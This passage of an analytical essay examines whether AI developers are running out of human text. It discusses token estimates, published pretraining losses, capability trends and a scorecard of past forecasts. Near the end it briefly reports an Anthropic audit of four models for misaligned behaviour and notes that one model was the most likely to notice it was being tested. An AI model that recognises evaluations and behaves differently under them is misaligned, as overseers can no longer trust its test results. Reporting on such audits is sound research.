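| 2,000 (hundredfold overtraining) | 183 trillion | 316 trillion | 408 trillion |

For most Claude models, the likely amount is tens of trillions of tokens, about the same as the open models disclose. The last row is an extreme, but Patel and Han write that developers overtrain frontier models by up to a hundredfold. A model overtrained that much at 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 91 billion active parameters, a plausible size. Compute alone therefore can't rule out that some laboratory has already trained on more than Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, though doing so would take a very large run and extreme overtraining.

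Nesov has lowered his estimates of demand. He now guesses that Claude Opus 4, with about 450 billion active parameters, was trained on 60 tokens per parameter, half his earlier figure, for a total of 27 trillion tokens. He had expected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, but Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run to January 2027, and he guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 60 to 240 tokens per parameter, that run would need between 120 and 245 trillion tokens. If he is right, it probably won't use the whole effective stock, but it would need more than all the distinct usable text that Epoch AI counted.

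### Did models stop learning from text?

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess how well the leading companies' pretraining was going. Then OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), and Anthropic followed twelve days later (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

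The figures below come from 机器之心, except those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
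| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

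The two companies' test losses aren't comparable, because each company used its own test text. OpenAI used its own program code, which is easy to predict. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of only about 2.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to about 2.1.

OpenAI's pretraining did stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 is the exception, but its loss was only 4% lower than GPT-4's, with about ten times the compute. The 2020 scaling laws predict a drop of about 11% from that increase in compute when text is ample. The comparison is loose, since those laws came from web text and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Still, the loss was measured on code, and Bloomberg's sources had blamed the model's weaknesses on a lack of code.

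Pretraining losses then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.029 in the 22 months to April 2026 and by another 0.025 in the next seven months, though the later figure includes an unreleased model.

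A change that sudden can hardly be due to the supply of human text, which grows slowly. The explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. If so, a shortage of text wasn't the main cause of the stall, since the company overcame it without waiting for people to write more.

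The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI's test set is small, and recent models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at predicting other text. Ivanov checked the second concern on 19 open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026). Models that predicted code well also tended to predict web pages and other text well, so the choice of test text probably matters little. Anthropic's falling loss is consistent with this.

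Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining still works, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Plotting them against the amount of distinct human text would be even more useful. Without that plot, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from new text and how much from synthetic data, better filtering or better algorithms. Kaplan attributes recent gains in ability mostly to algorithms.

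### Progress outside pretraining

Models have gained real abilities as their loss has fallen. OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and Kaplan accepts this result. According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

But capability also rose with little or no change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores more than ten points higher.

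By Ivanov's figures, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Among models with the same loss, newer ones still improved by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast, so roughly half of the overall gain came with better pretraining. Whether the same split applies to the closed laboratories is unknown.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising faster in April 2024, eight months before Sutskever announced peak data. Over the next two years or so, the score rose almost twice as fast as before. Progress on METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

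nostalgebraist disputes the idea that progress has sped up twice. In a comment from late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving later. Either way, progress has not slowed on this index. Some insiders had still hoped for more: Natural 20's *I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow* takes its title from a remark that Pachocki made in April 2026.

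Kaplan also gave new evidence on whether relying more on rewards makes AI riskier. He objected to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, which he thought would push them towards smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. A shortage of text would create the same incentive. Anthropic had given four models the same later training and then audited them for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

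### Scoring the forecasts

The table scores the main forecasts as of December 2026. "Too early" means that the date lies ahead.

| Forecast | Text used up? | Datasets stop growing? | Progress slows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, 2020: at least ten times Common Crawl is available | Right that it would last | Right that they could grow tenfold | Right so far that a shortage would cost little |
| nostalgebraist, 2022: too little text for the next models | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
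| Epoch AI, 2022: good text gone by about 2026 | Wrong | Wrong | Too early: 20% chance by 2040 |
| Shumailov and colleagues, 2023: machine text makes later models worse | Not predicted | Not predicted | Wrong so far |
| Epoch AI, 2024: one run uses all useful public text between 2026 and 2032 | Too early | Growth on trend in 2025, below it in 2026 for the disclosed models | Right so far that developers would cope |
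| Aschenbrenner, 2024: a stall or a speed-up | Wrong that Llama 3 used nearly everything | Not predicted | A speed-up, perhaps for other reasons |
| Sutskever, 2024: pretraining as we know it will end | No date | Not predicted | Right that other methods would carry progress |
| Musk, 2025: text ran out in 2024 | Wrong | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Nesov, 2025: slowdown after 2028 | Too early, but demand is below his estimate | Too early | Too early |

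Sutskever's prediction is the hardest to score because it had no date and pretraining "as we know it" is a vague phrase, so almost any outcome would fit. For about a year after his talk, OpenAI's own figures supported him, as loss hardly moved while reasoning models improved quickly. But in 2026 pretraining improved faster than at any time since GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks a burst of further advances is possible as early as 2027. Someone could still defend the prediction by saying that pretraining with large amounts of synthetic text isn't pretraining "as we know it".

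The AI100 panel concluded that scaling is running into limits on data and compute. It is too early to judge that conclusion, but it came out in the same month as OpenAI's figures. Both can be right only if the companies are finding ways to improve pretraining that need little new text or compute. McCandlish's figures suggest that this is at least partly true at Anthropic.

Epoch AI's median date of 2028 may be slightly early. Epoch expected the text to run out with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest run in January 2027 uses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as Nesov guesses for Anthropic, and compute then grows fourfold a year, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would arrive in mid-2029. That date is well inside the forecast's 80% interval. Outsiders may not know when the text runs out unless the closed laboratories begin to publish token counts.
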